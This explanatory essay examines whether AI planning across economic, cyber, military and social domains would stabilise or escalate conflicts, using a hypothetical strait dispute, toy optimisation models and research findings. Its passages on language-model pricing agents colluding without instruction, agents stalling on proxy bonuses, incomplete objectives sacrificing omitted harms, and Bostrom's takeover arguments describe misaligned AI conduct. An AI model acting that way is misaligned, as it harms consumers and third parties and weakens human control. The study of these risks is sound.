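# AI planning across economic, cyber, military and social systems: joint optimisation, escalation and coordinated influence

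## What are the economic, cyber, kinetic and social domains?

Joint optimisation across domains means choosing economic, cyber, kinetic (physical force) and social actions together to serve one goal, taking into account how each action changes the effects of the others. Governments have long tried to do some of this by committee. In most governments, though, separate bodies handle trade and money, computer networks, the armed forces and public opinion, each with its own staff, laws and idea of success. An AI system could in principle plan across all four domains at once, but it is an open question whether that would make international disputes easier to settle or more dangerous.

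Two states, Marenia and Tolvia, lie on opposite sides of a narrow strait. Tolvia has begun charging every passing ship a toll and detaining those that refuse to pay. Marenia exports its oil through the strait and wants the toll removed. Its government is considering four proposals. The finance ministry would freeze the accounts of Tolvia's shipping companies and forbid banks to handle their payments. The cyber agency would break into the software that assigns berths and cranes at Tolvia's main port, so that containers pile up on the quay. The navy would blockade the port. An information office would run a campaign, partly under false names, to persuade Tolvian voters that the toll enriches a few officials and raises the price of bread.

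Each proposal belongs to a different domain, meaning a field of action with its own tools, rules and responsible bodies. The economic domain covers action on trade, money and supplies, from sanctions and tariffs to loans offered as a reward. The cyber domain covers action on computers and networks, and through them on whatever they control. The kinetic domain covers physical force, used or threatened. A blockade is kinetic even if nobody fires, because merchant captains obey it because of the guns. The social domain covers action on what people believe and how they behave in groups. The domains overlap a little, since Marenia's false accounts travel over computer networks and its blockade is meant to hurt trade. Actions are therefore sorted by what they work on first, so the false accounts are social because they work on opinions, and the blockade is kinetic because it works on ships.

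Conflict over the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, has involved all four domains. The strait carries about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas supply, and during the war that began in February 2026, the United States blockaded Iranian shipping there while Iran laid mines and repeatedly closed the strait (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Strait of Hormuz*). An Iranian official reported a cyberattack on a port at the strait, and another official indicated that the investigation was still open (Crisis Group). During the 2026 war, Iran also published AI-generated images through state-affiliated channels and used inauthentic social media accounts (Tuquero, 2026). The economic side consisted mostly of sanctions on Iranian oil.

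### How the domains differ

The properties that matter most when combining these actions are how fast they work, whether they can be undone, who can see them, and who has to approve them. The table gives the usual case, and each entry has exceptions.

| Domain | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Hours to announce, weeks or months to hurt | High for the measure itself, lower for lost trade | Public | Finance and foreign ministries, under statute |
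| Cyber | Often months to prepare, seconds to trigger | Often high, once the victim finds the intrusion | Hidden at least until it takes effect | Senior ministers or a military command |
| Kinetic | Hours or days if forces are nearby | Low | Mostly public | Head of state or government, through the chain of command |
| Social | Hours to spread, much longer to change minds | Low, since nobody can recall a rumour | Message public, sender often hidden | Varies widely; private groups need no approval |

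Kinetic action can be faster than people expect. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced on 12 April 2026 that its blockade of Iranian ports would begin the next morning (Janes, 2026). Cyber operations are usually slower than they look. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that a gain in their speed, their intensity or the attacker's control over them tends to reduce the other two. Marenia's cyber agency could perhaps crash the port's computers this week, but only crudely and with some risk that the same fault disables a hospital. It might need six months of covert study to slow the cranes without affecting anything else.

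Writers disagree about how much of that delay is unavoidable. One, in the defence policy website War on the Rocks, uses the same trade-off to criticise US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force. He argues that it takes weeks or months to carry out operations that could help in a crisis within hours, because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency and not because the technology requires the wait. If he is right, a reorganisation or a faster planner would recover much of the lost time. On Maschmeyer's account, the added speed would still weaken the effects or loosen control to some extent.

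Social action spreads the fastest of the four. In the first days of the Iran war, Chopra (2026), in *'Narrative war'*, described falsehoods that often travelled faster than the facts. Speed is a poor guide to influence, however. Marenia's story about corrupt officials may reach every phone in Tolvia by evening without changing voters' minds.

How easily an action can be undone depends largely on who controls it. A government can easily lift or restore a sanction it imposed. The United States gave Iran a temporary waiver for oil exports in a memorandum of June 2026, then revoked it in July after attacks on at least three commercial ships, according to DW. After a cyber intrusion, the victim usually has to undo the damage. Once defenders find the intrusion, they can revoke the stolen passwords, patch the software and remove the malicious code, as Maschmeyer explains in an article for Lawfare,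 a publication on law and security. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, and mines can remain in the water after the order to lay them is withdrawn. Late in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy said that a third oil tanker had caught fire after striking a mine near the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz*.

An action's visibility determines what it can be used for. A blockade has to be public, since ships cannot obey an order they have not heard. *Politics by many other means* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2020) argues that large armies make threats believable because they are hard to hide and expensive to keep in the field. Tools that depend on secrecy are poor at making threats believable. Marenia cannot tell Tolvia to drop the toll or suffer an attack through a particular hole in its crane software, because Tolvia would quickly close the hole.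 Digital Watch's *UK National Cyber Force outlines how it conducts responsible cyber operations* describes British operations as covert, and sometimes designed so that adversaries do not realise a cyber operation caused their problems. Cyber operations can also be hard for outsiders to see. The editor's introduction to *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) calls the cyber side of the Iran war one of its hardest parts to observe.

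Different authorities approve action in each domain. A presidential proclamation authorised the American blockade. In Britain, senior ministers approve operations such as interference with computer equipment under statutes of 1994 and 2016, according to King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber*. Foreign ministries and other national bodies handle most sanctions and information campaigns, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods. In Marenia, then, the proposals need four separate approvals before they can be carried out. Anyone who wanted to run them as a single plan would need all four, or an authority that overrides them.

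### Other ways of dividing the field

Armed forces use a different list of domains. The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Multi-Domain Multinational Understanding* (2022) defines a domain as a sphere in which people carry out distinct groups of activities, which is close to the sense above, but it lists land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Of the 17 countries and organisations whose domains it tabulates, almost all recognise those five (Spain merges air and space), a few add information, the electromagnetic spectrum or a "cognitive" domain, and none includes an economic one. A blockade by ships and aircraft spans two military domains but only one of the four used here, while cyber appears on both lists. Armed forces generally use "multi-domain operations" to mean coordinating activities across the five military domains and, in NATO's case, aligning them with civilian measures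 such as sanctions.

The boundaries between domains are a matter of convenience. Lindsay and Gartzke use "domain" loosely, for categories of military technology that work in interestingly different ways. They accept that economic statecraft could count as a domain but leave it out to keep their comparison manageable. Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, two Chinese colonels, took a much broader view when they wrote on "unrestricted warfare" after the 1991 Gulf War. *Synthesizing Strategic Frameworks for Great Power Competition* (Holtz, 2025) summarises their proposal as combining actions across political, economic, technological, cultural and psychological domains.

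A second list, common in American military education, is DIME: the diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments of a state. The last three correspond roughly to the social, kinetic and economic domains. Cyber has no letter of its own, and an attack on port software could count as military or informational. The larger difference is that DIME includes diplomacy. In *The Problem with Thinking in DIME*, O'Connor, himself a diplomat, objects that diplomacy has no power of its own. He argues that it moves other governments because it is backed by arms, money and influence over opinion, and that its main function is to decide how to apply them. Diplomacy is not a fifth domain here for the same reason. When Marenia's ambassador asks Tolvia to drop the toll, the frozen accounts and waiting ships give Tolvia a reason to agree.

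That argument is persuasive up to a point, but leaving diplomacy off the list has a drawback, because talks are also how disputes end. A planner that can choose only among sanctions, intrusions, blockades and publicity can press Tolvia in many ways, but it has no obvious way to offer Tolvia a lower toll under joint management.

### Objectives, couplings and crises

An objective is the quantity that a planner, human or machine, tries to maximise. Marenia might choose the number of ships that pass through the strait each day without paying the toll. The choice matters because planners told instead to cut Tolvia's toll income could succeed by frightening all shipping out of the strait, which would leave Marenia's own oil in harbour.

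Optimisation means searching the available actions for those that best achieve the objective. Marenia's agencies would normally do this separately. The finance ministry would measure its success by the money frozen, the cyber agency by the hours of delay at the port, the navy by the ships turned back, and the information office by the people reached. All four could report good results while the toll stayed in place. Joint optimisation would judge every action by the one number Marenia cares about, and would account for how the actions affect one another.

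The four domains strongly affect one another through couplings, which are links through which a change in one system alters another. If the navy blockades the port, few ships arrive, so the cyber agency's months of work to slow the cranes are wasted. The blockade also raises the price of bread, which the information office has been blaming on corrupt officials. Tolvian voters can now see foreign warships from the beach and may blame the blockade instead. Couplings also affect countries outside the conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz sent ships around the southern tip of Africa and contributed to fuel shortages and blackouts in several Asian countries.

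Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Marenia's navy escalates in intensity if it fires on ships instead of turning them back. Tolvia escalates in scope if it answers the frozen accounts by mining the approaches to Marenia's oil terminal, which moves an economic dispute into the kinetic domain. In a similar case in April 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again and fired on ships in retaliation for the American blockade, according to *Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over U.S. blockade and fires on ships* (Metz and Magdy, 2026). That August, the United States prepared sanctions against Iran's trading partners, and Iran vowed to stop all oil exports from the Gulf if the "economic war" continued, according to *US vows 'economic D-Day' as Iran threatens to halt all oil exports* (Ghania and Singh, 2026).

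A firebreak is a boundary that the parties to a conflict recognise and hesitate to cross. Marenia and Tolvia, for example, might tamper with each other's port computers for a year without firing a shot, because both regard the first death as a different kind of event. The term comes from the strip of bare ground that stops a forest fire. Researchers have used wargames to study how well political firebreaks work.

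Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Suppose Tolvia keeps all its anti-ship missiles at one fixed site on the coast. Marenia could destroy them in a surprise attack. Tolvia knows this and has a reason to fire them while it still can, which gives Marenia a reason to attack sooner. If the missiles were on trucks scattered through the hills, both sides would have less reason to strike first.

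An action in another domain can disturb that calm. Tolvia's engineers may find an intruder in the network that connects the trucks to headquarters, and they may be unable to tell whether Marenia is listening or preparing to attack. Recent practice supports the suspicion of an attack. US Cyber Command disrupted Iranian communications to prepare for the bombing of February 2026, as reported in The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Uren (2026), in *The Four-Hour Cyber War on Iran*, adds that such operations can make a difference only briefly once a war has started. An attacker will want to use such a short-lived advantage at the outset, so a defender who discovers the intrusion has reason to act quickly.

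No discipline studies joint optimisation by AI as its own subject. Strategists study threats, firebreaks and first strikes, but even in that field Lindsay and Gartzke compare military domains one at a time and set aside the problem of combining them. Economists study sanctions and markets, and network scientists study how failures spread from one system to another. AI researchers test how AI agents, which are systems that act with tools over many steps, behave in games, staged environments and simulated crises. Most of this work was not designed to study one system planning across all four domains, and its relevance to that question ranges from direct to slight.

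This example helps to examine three subjects. The first is joint optimisation, meaning what Marenia could achieve with a single planner that its four agencies could not achieve separately. The second is stability, since the planner might find a way to end the toll without bloodshed or might give Tolvia new reasons to shoot first. The third is the record of unintended effects, both in linked infrastructure and markets and from AI agents that pursued a goal by means their operators had not foreseen.

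## What changes when one system plans across all the domains at once?

A single planner can do better than separate agencies only where the domains affect one another. If Marenia's sanctions worked equally well with or without a slowdown at Tolvia's port, the finance ministry and the cyber agency could each find its own best action, and planning the two together would not improve the result. A simplified version of the dispute, with only these two measures, is enough to work out how much a planner could gain from a coupling between them and what it might do to exploit that coupling.

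### Sanctions and cyber pressure in numbers

Let e be the strength of the sanctions and c the strength of the cyber pressure on the port. Suppose that together they bring Marenia a benefit, counted in extra toll-free passages, of

4e − e² + 4c − c² + ec.

The terms 4e − e² represent the effect of sanctions alone. This effect grows as mild sanctions are tightened but shrinks once they are harsh, because Tolvia's shippers find other lenders and Marenia's own customers start to worry about their accounts. The terms 4c − c² represent the effect of cyber pressure in the same way. The last term, ec, is the coupling between the two. A company with frozen accounts cannot hire trucks to get around the slow cranes, so each measure makes the other more damaging.

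Suppose the finance ministry's performance review counts only 4e − e². The ministry will tighten sanctions to e = 2, where its score peaks at 4. By the same reasoning, the cyber agency will choose c = 2 and also score 4. The coupling adds another 4 that neither agency was aiming for, bringing the total to 12.

A joint planner maximises the whole formula. The benefit stops rising with e when 4 − 2e + c = 0, and with c when 4 − 2c + e = 0. Both hold only at e = c = 4, where the total is 16. Joint optimisation therefore raises the benefit by a third by doubling the pressure in both domains. Each measure is now past the level that would be best on its own. The sanctions' own terms sum to zero, as do the cyber terms, so all 16 units come from the coupling. An auditor who reviewed only the sanctions would find no net benefit.

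The plan also depends on both the sanctions and the cyber operation going ahead. If the ministry imposes sanctions at e = 4 and the minister responsible for cyber operations then refuses permission, the benefit is zero. Milder sanctions alone would have produced a benefit of 4. Plans that rely heavily on couplings between domains have this practical drawback when each domain has its own approving authority.

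Marenia can reach e = c = 4 without a single planner if its two separate agencies each receive the whole formula as their objective and can see the other's latest move. The ministry's best reply to any c is e = 2 + c/2, so when it sees the cyber agency at 2, it moves to 3. The cyber agency then moves to 3.5, the ministry to 3.75, and both approach 4. This works because the formula is smooth and has a single peak. If there were several peaks, agencies adjusting one at a time could get stuck on a low one that they could leave only by moving together. A joint planner would then have an advantage that good communication alone does not provide.

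### What sharing an objective and sharing information are worth

Economists call an organisation a team when its members want the same thing but know different things and control different actions. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed much of the theory of teams, and *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958) is an early draft of part of their book on it. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a team's task as choosing rules for gathering information, by observation or by talking to one another, and rules for acting on it, to maximise their shared payoff.

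The theory can also calculate how much a message between agencies adds to the benefit. Suppose the sanctions term is 6e instead of 4e if Tolvia's shippers depend heavily on foreign banks, and 2e if they hardly depend on them at all. The two cases are equally likely, and only the finance ministry knows which is true. If each agency looks only at its own terms, the average benefit is 13. If both pursue the full objective but never communicate, the cyber agency holds c at 4, the ministry sets e at 5 or 3 depending on what it knows, and the average rises to 17. If the ministry also tells the cyber agency what it knows, the cyber agency can adjust c too, and the average rises by another ⅓, to 17⅓.

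In this case, a common objective is worth twelve times as much as the message. A single AI planner would supply both the objective and the message, but a government could obtain most of the gain by changing what it rewards its agencies for. This would be hard because ministries have their own budgets and reputations to protect. Groves dropped the assumption that everyone shares the leader's goals and asked what incentives would make people behave as a team. AI systems given the same objective might fit the original theory better than rival ministries do, if they actually pursued that objective.

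The value of the message about the banks also depends on how strong the coupling is. If the coupling were a tenth as strong, the message would be worth about 0.0025 to the cyber agency's planning. With no coupling it would be worth nothing, because the agency would do the same thing with or without it.

Sanctions and cyber pressure are complements here: more of one makes the other more useful. Other measures, such as the naval blockade and the crane slowdown, are substitutes, so more of one makes the other less useful. Changing the last term from + ec to − ec represents substitutes. Agencies that consider only their own terms still choose 2 and 2, and now earn 4 in total. A joint planner chooses 4/3 for each and earns 5⅓, because it accounts for the overlap between the two measures. Joint planning therefore increases pressure where measures reinforce one another and reduces it where they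 overlap.

### Harms that the objective leaves out

A landlocked neighbour of Tolvia imports its grain through the same port. It can cope with slow cranes by paying extra for storage, and with banking restrictions by paying on arrival, but it cannot easily do both. Suppose its loss is therefore ec. Marenia's objective counts toll-free ships but not the neighbour's loss.

| Who chooses | e and c | Benefit to Marenia | Harm to the neighbour | Net value |
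|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agencies, own terms only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Joint planner, harm omitted | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Joint planner, harm included | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Compared with the separate agencies, the planner with the incomplete objective gains 4 more for Marenia but does 12 more harm to the neighbour, even though its calculations are correct. The agencies do as well as a planner that counts everything, but only by luck, because they ignore both the harm and the coupling, and the two exactly cancel. If the harm were less than a third of ec, the joint plan would be better overall than the agencies' choices, even with the neighbour left out of its objective.

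With a larger harm, the agencies do worse than a planner that counts the neighbour. If the neighbour loses 2ec, the agencies still choose 2 and 2, and the net value is 4. A planner that counted the neighbour's loss would reduce both measures to 4/3, for a net value of 5⅓. This is the best humanitarian argument for joint planning. The harm comes from the combination of measures, so it appears in neither agency's figures and neither has a reason to hold back. A planner responsible for both measures can at least include the harm in its objective. If it leaves the harm out, however, it chooses 4 and 4 as before, and the net value is −16.

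Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world by a set of attributes, and a person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each one. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so that at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. A machine has an objective that counts only some of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. It raises this objective step by step, moving only through feasible states, until the objective is as high as it can go or, if there is no maximum, without end.

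If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete objective is disastrous. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded, so that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse). Every incomplete objective of this type then eventually drives the person's utility down to any chosen level, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if every incomplete objective has this effect, the sets must be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell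 also give simpler conditions that guarantee compactness. As an attribute grows, its marginal value divided by its marginal resource cost must never rise and must shrink towards zero. That marginal cost must stay above some positive number, and both utility and resource use must be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Separate terms exclude interactions between attributes, so anyone applying the result to closely linked domains would have to check the general condition instead.

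In one example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system that ranks posts to pursue only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

That early rise matters in practice because governments usually stop long before the limit. The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation leads but gives no timescale. Marenia's planner stops at 4 because further pressure no longer helps Marenia, and the net loss compared with separate agencies is limited to 8. The theorem also isn't specific to joint planning, since a finance ministry with a narrow enough target could go wrong in the same way. However, a planner with four domains has more to trade away, because it can give up something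 in any domain for a gain in another, while the ministry can sacrifice only what sanctions affect.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies, now assuming that utility is smooth and concave and the resource constraint is smooth and convex. The first is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its objective is then a real gain, but the designers must find a way to protect many attributes they did not list. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off at once, since it might do great damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. If the machine wastes nothing, and people keep resetting its objective to whatever they currently value most per unit of resources, each step makes things better as long as the world changes little between reviews. A cabinet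 that met weekly could probably supervise sanctions this way, but a prepared cyber operation can take effect in seconds, so the planner would need permission before each one.

Marenia might try to help its planner by keeping the agencies' old performance measures as small bonuses, such as credit for every account frozen. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows why even a small bonus can be dangerous. In its example, an agent can stay at an intermediate stage or go on to the final goal, which brings a large reward followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate stage a twentieth of the final reward, the agent scores best by staying there forever. For Marenia's planner, a dispute with many frozen accounts might likewise score better than a settled one. The example assumes that the final reward is rare and that the bonus can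 be collected forever. A bonus that ran out would give the planner less reason to stall.

### The best-looking plan and its hidden error

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the true value of each plan, but a real planner has only estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens because choosing the highest estimate selects for overestimates as well as for good options.

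*Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The gap grows with the number of options. The highest-rated of 10 equally good plans is overestimated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the highest-rated of 100 by about 2.5, and the highest-rated of 10,000 by about 3.9.

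The curse is smaller when the options really differ in value, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen on its merits. When the three options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and when they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the article, made after they found an error in their simulation. The original article reported 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse is considerably more persistent than they first reported.

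A joint planner does not necessarily overestimate its plan's value far more than separate agencies would, even though ten options in each of four domains make 10,000 combinations. If the domains do not interact, the value of a combination is the sum of its four parts. The best-looking combination then consists of the best-looking option in each domain, which is what the agencies would have chosen anyway. Both the planner and the agencies overestimate the total value by about 6.2, four times the overestimate for one choice among ten options.

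The difference appears when the planner also has to estimate how the options affect one another. Unlike agencies that ignore these effects, the planner selects for errors in them, because a combination can rank first on the strength of a synergy that exists only in the estimates. If each of the 10,000 combinations had its own independent interaction error, again with a standard deviation of one, the exaggeration would rise from about 6.2 to somewhere below 8.6. In practice the increase would be smaller, because many combinations would share the same errors. One wrong belief about banks and cranes, for example, affects every plan that uses both.

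The usual correction is to trust extreme estimates less. Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards the average of comparable options, and moves it further when the estimates are noisy. If the true values vary about as much as the errors do, the planner should halve an option's apparent lead over the average. A paper on multilevel decision trees published a year later overlapped heavily with theirs and used the same method, according to its co-author's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But the planner needs comparable cases to estimate how large its errors are. Marenia may have dozens of past sanctions to learn from, but few in which it also slowed a port.

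### What counts as one system?

The examples suggest a test for joint planning. If the sanctions change when their effect on the port changes, someone or something is taking the coupling into account. When the coupling is written as k times ec, k measures its strength. Agencies that look only at their own terms choose 2 whatever k is, whereas a joint planner chooses 4/(2 − k), as long as k is below 2. The result doesn't depend on how many computers or offices are involved, since two ministries that shared an objective and watched each other would pass, while a single AI model that answered four ministries' questions separately would fail.

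Many copies of one model are an intermediate case. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition could favour groups of related software copies of human minds whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups might override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems. Copies of a language model may have much less in common than the members of such groups. They start with the same training, but a finance ministry's copy told to freeze money and a navy's copy told to stop ships have different objectives and see different information.

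Separate algorithms can also reach something like a joint plan without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) made two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to maximise its own profit, and the two could not communicate. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the prices in the previous round, and updated one entry after every round. Their profits reached between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is what a single owner of both firms would earn.

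The pricing programs kept prices high by learning to punish price cuts. When one program cut its price, the other also charged low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a price cut, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Making the programs give little weight to future profits had a similar effect.

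Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average at a typical setting, far too many for most shops. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to the firms, and that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, largely removed the delay by using GPT-4, which needs no special training. They ran it in a similar market for 300 rounds and told it in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level under both of the instructions they tried, but were lower when the instruction mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor. The other instruction, which simply repeated the importance of profit, brought the two firms close to the profit a single owner would earn.

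Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause in the short plans that the agents wrote themselves from round to round. Many of the plans that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. When the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices than it otherwise would have. The main results also held with the newer model GPT-5.2.

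In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when competing sellers use different AI models. Each market had four sellers, run by various combinations of inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Overall, profits in the mixed markets were not significantly lower than in the single-model markets, although the market with one of each model was less collusive than the average single-model market. Using the same model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sellers to coordinate.

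Some evidence also comes from real markets. According to a study that Lee cites, margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

All of this concerns sellers making one type of move in one market. An experiment with two products comes a little closer to action across domains. Lin and colleagues (2024) had two firms run by language models choose how much of each product to make. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make at lower cost. In effect, each took account of both products and its rival while pursuing only its own interests. *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on that experiment, notes that the firms had persistent memory and did not communicate directly.

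It is uncertain how far these results carry over to states and agencies. In the experiments, every seller could see every price, or at least the effects of its rivals' choices on its own sales. Cyber operations are often secret even from other parts of the same government, and an algorithm cannot adapt to something it cannot observe. But agencies, unlike sellers, are supposed to share an objective from the start, so coordination should be easier for agencies in that respect. The experiments do establish that separate ownership and a ban on communication are not enough to keep decisions independent.

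### A unified strategist or a set of services

Writers on advanced AI have long disagreed about whether to imagine it as one strategist or as many tools. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes the extreme case of unity, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, or a population whose values had converged enough for it to act as one. A singleton could also contain many independent people pursuing their own goals.

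Marenia's planner is far from being a singleton, because Tolvia is free to respond, but Bostrom's main arguments still apply at this smaller scale. A singleton could end arms races and other problems that arise because no one is in charge, much as one planner can stop a blockade from wasting a cyber operation. But if a singleton goes wrong, everything goes wrong with it, whereas in a divided world other states can overtake a failing one, take in its emigrants or provide an example for reformers. Marenia's four agencies offer a weak version of that protection, because if they hold different views of Tolvian politics, some of them may be right. A joint planner with a mistaken view would build it into all four campaigns.

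In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that restrain people from using a decisive advantage might not restrain an AI system, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. One of them is caution about large gambles. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A planner that maximises the expected number of toll-free ships values 50 ships for certain exactly as much as an even chance of 100 or none. If the odds were slightly better than even, it would take the gamble, even though losing might mean a war. To make the planner cautious, Marenia would have to write caution into its objective.

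Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks it is misleading to picture advanced AI as a single strategist. He expects many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or predicting what people would approve of. He argues that putting rational parts together does not produce one rational whole, since there is no standard way to combine their goals and they may compete or criticise one another's work. He regards this competition and criticism as useful safeguards, because a client who distrusts one service can consult a rival, which would be impossible if both were the same agent.

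Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation is not always more dangerous. A system optimised to do one task efficiently tends to lose abilities it does not need, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. If the objective is limited in time and space and penalises side effects, better optimisation produces fewer of them. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, because penalising all the side effects that matter would make the objective complete. In the strait, the penalties are hard to specify. Even if a service is instructed to slow the cranes without harming anyone, someone still has to tell it that the neighbour's grain comes through the port.

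Drexler expects people to stay in charge of top-level decisions. Speed matters in firing a defensive missile, but there is usually time to think about strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can offer excellent options instead. He suggests that it present several plans with their costs, benefits and risks, without trying to steer the choice. This would keep Marenia's cabinet in control of the goal. But every plan might combine all four domains, and ministers who could judge only their own part would have trouble knowing what to change.

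The pricing experiments both support and qualify Drexler's view. He points out that a fixed function, which gives the same answer to the same question and cannot adapt to another system's purposes, has no means of colluding. Calvano and colleagues' programs stopped colluding when they lost their memory. The language-model sellers, however, keep notes and adjust to one another, as today's AI agents generally do. Drexler also warns that services will often interact in perverse ways and that unwanted agent-like behaviour could emerge from them. His later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, covers language models and still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Designers can therefore choose to divide AI into services and maintain that division, but it will not protect them automatically.

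### How large are the gains likely to be?

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, gave a reason to expect modest gains from joint planning. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of each subsystem interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the parts of other subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and responds only to their overall behaviour in the long run. A bank's clerks, for example, deal with one another all day but with the port authority mostly through a few payments.

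If economic, cyber, military and social affairs are nearly decomposable, a joint planner gains little over separate agencies. In the sanctions example, the gain is 4k²/(2 − k), where k is the strength of the coupling. At k = 1 this is the gain of 4 calculated above. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the coupling, so at k = 0.1 it is only 0.02 on a total of about 8.4. That is a quarter of one per cent, too little for a government to reorganise its ministries.

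Simon's argument is weaker for a conflict over a strait. The parties choose measures partly for their effects in other domains, and a blockade with no economic effect would have little point. Links between domains that are normally weak can also become strong in a crisis, when a disturbance in one system spreads to others. The links may therefore be strongest when a government would most want to use a joint planner, which is also when it has the least relevant experience.

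Simon is also known for the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people and organisations decide with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation, and so often settle for an option that is good enough. A fast AI planner would relax the limit on calculation much more than the limit on knowledge. Suppose the planner estimates the coupling k at 1 when it is actually 0.5. It chooses 4 and 4, and Marenia gets 8. The separate agencies, which ignore the coupling, choose 2 and 2, and Marenia gets 10. With the right estimate, the planner would get 10⅔. In this example, a planner that estimates k at 1 outperforms the agencies only if the true value is above ⅔.

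Overestimating the coupling and omitting a harm distort the calculation in the same way. Leaving out a harm equal to half of ec is equivalent to believing that k = 1 when, counting the effects on everyone, it is 0.5. Better data on how ports and banks interact could correct an overestimate, but it would not help the neighbour until someone in Marenia decided that the neighbour's grain should count.

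## How far have governments already joined the domains up with AI?

Armed forces have wanted something like Marenia's joint planner for years, though mostly for a smaller set of tools. The US Army began developing multi-domain operations in the 2010s and made them its official doctrine in 2022. The aim is to use an advantage in one military domain to open a gap in another. For example, a cyber unit might blind a radar so that aircraft can fly past it and hit the guns holding up the infantry. NATO took up a similar concept. Part of the appeal is the hope of winning without a war of attrition. *NATO commanders see multi-domain operations as antidote to Russian way of war* (Adamowski, 2026) quotes an American general who contrasted NATO's forces with a Russian army that he said was losing 30,000 soldiers a month in Ukraine.

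Britain has proposed a more ambitious version. *Multi-Domain Integration*, a 2020 concept note from the Ministry of Defence, proposed planning military action together with the other instruments of national power and with allies. In Marenia, that would bring all four agencies into one plan. But the ministry cannot order such a plan, because the Foreign Office and the Treasury control British sanctions.

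Chinese military writers pay more attention to the enemy's couplings. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Engstrom (2018) explains that they see modern war as a contest between two systems of linked forces, sensors and command posts. An army wins by cutting the links that hold the enemy's system together, and it may not need to destroy most of the enemy's forces. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described a newer Chinese concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American system and strike them with several services at once. This is close to joint optimisation within the military domains. But the doctrine is evidence of what China's military wants, and there is little public evidence of how much of this it has built.

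### The American strategy of January 2026

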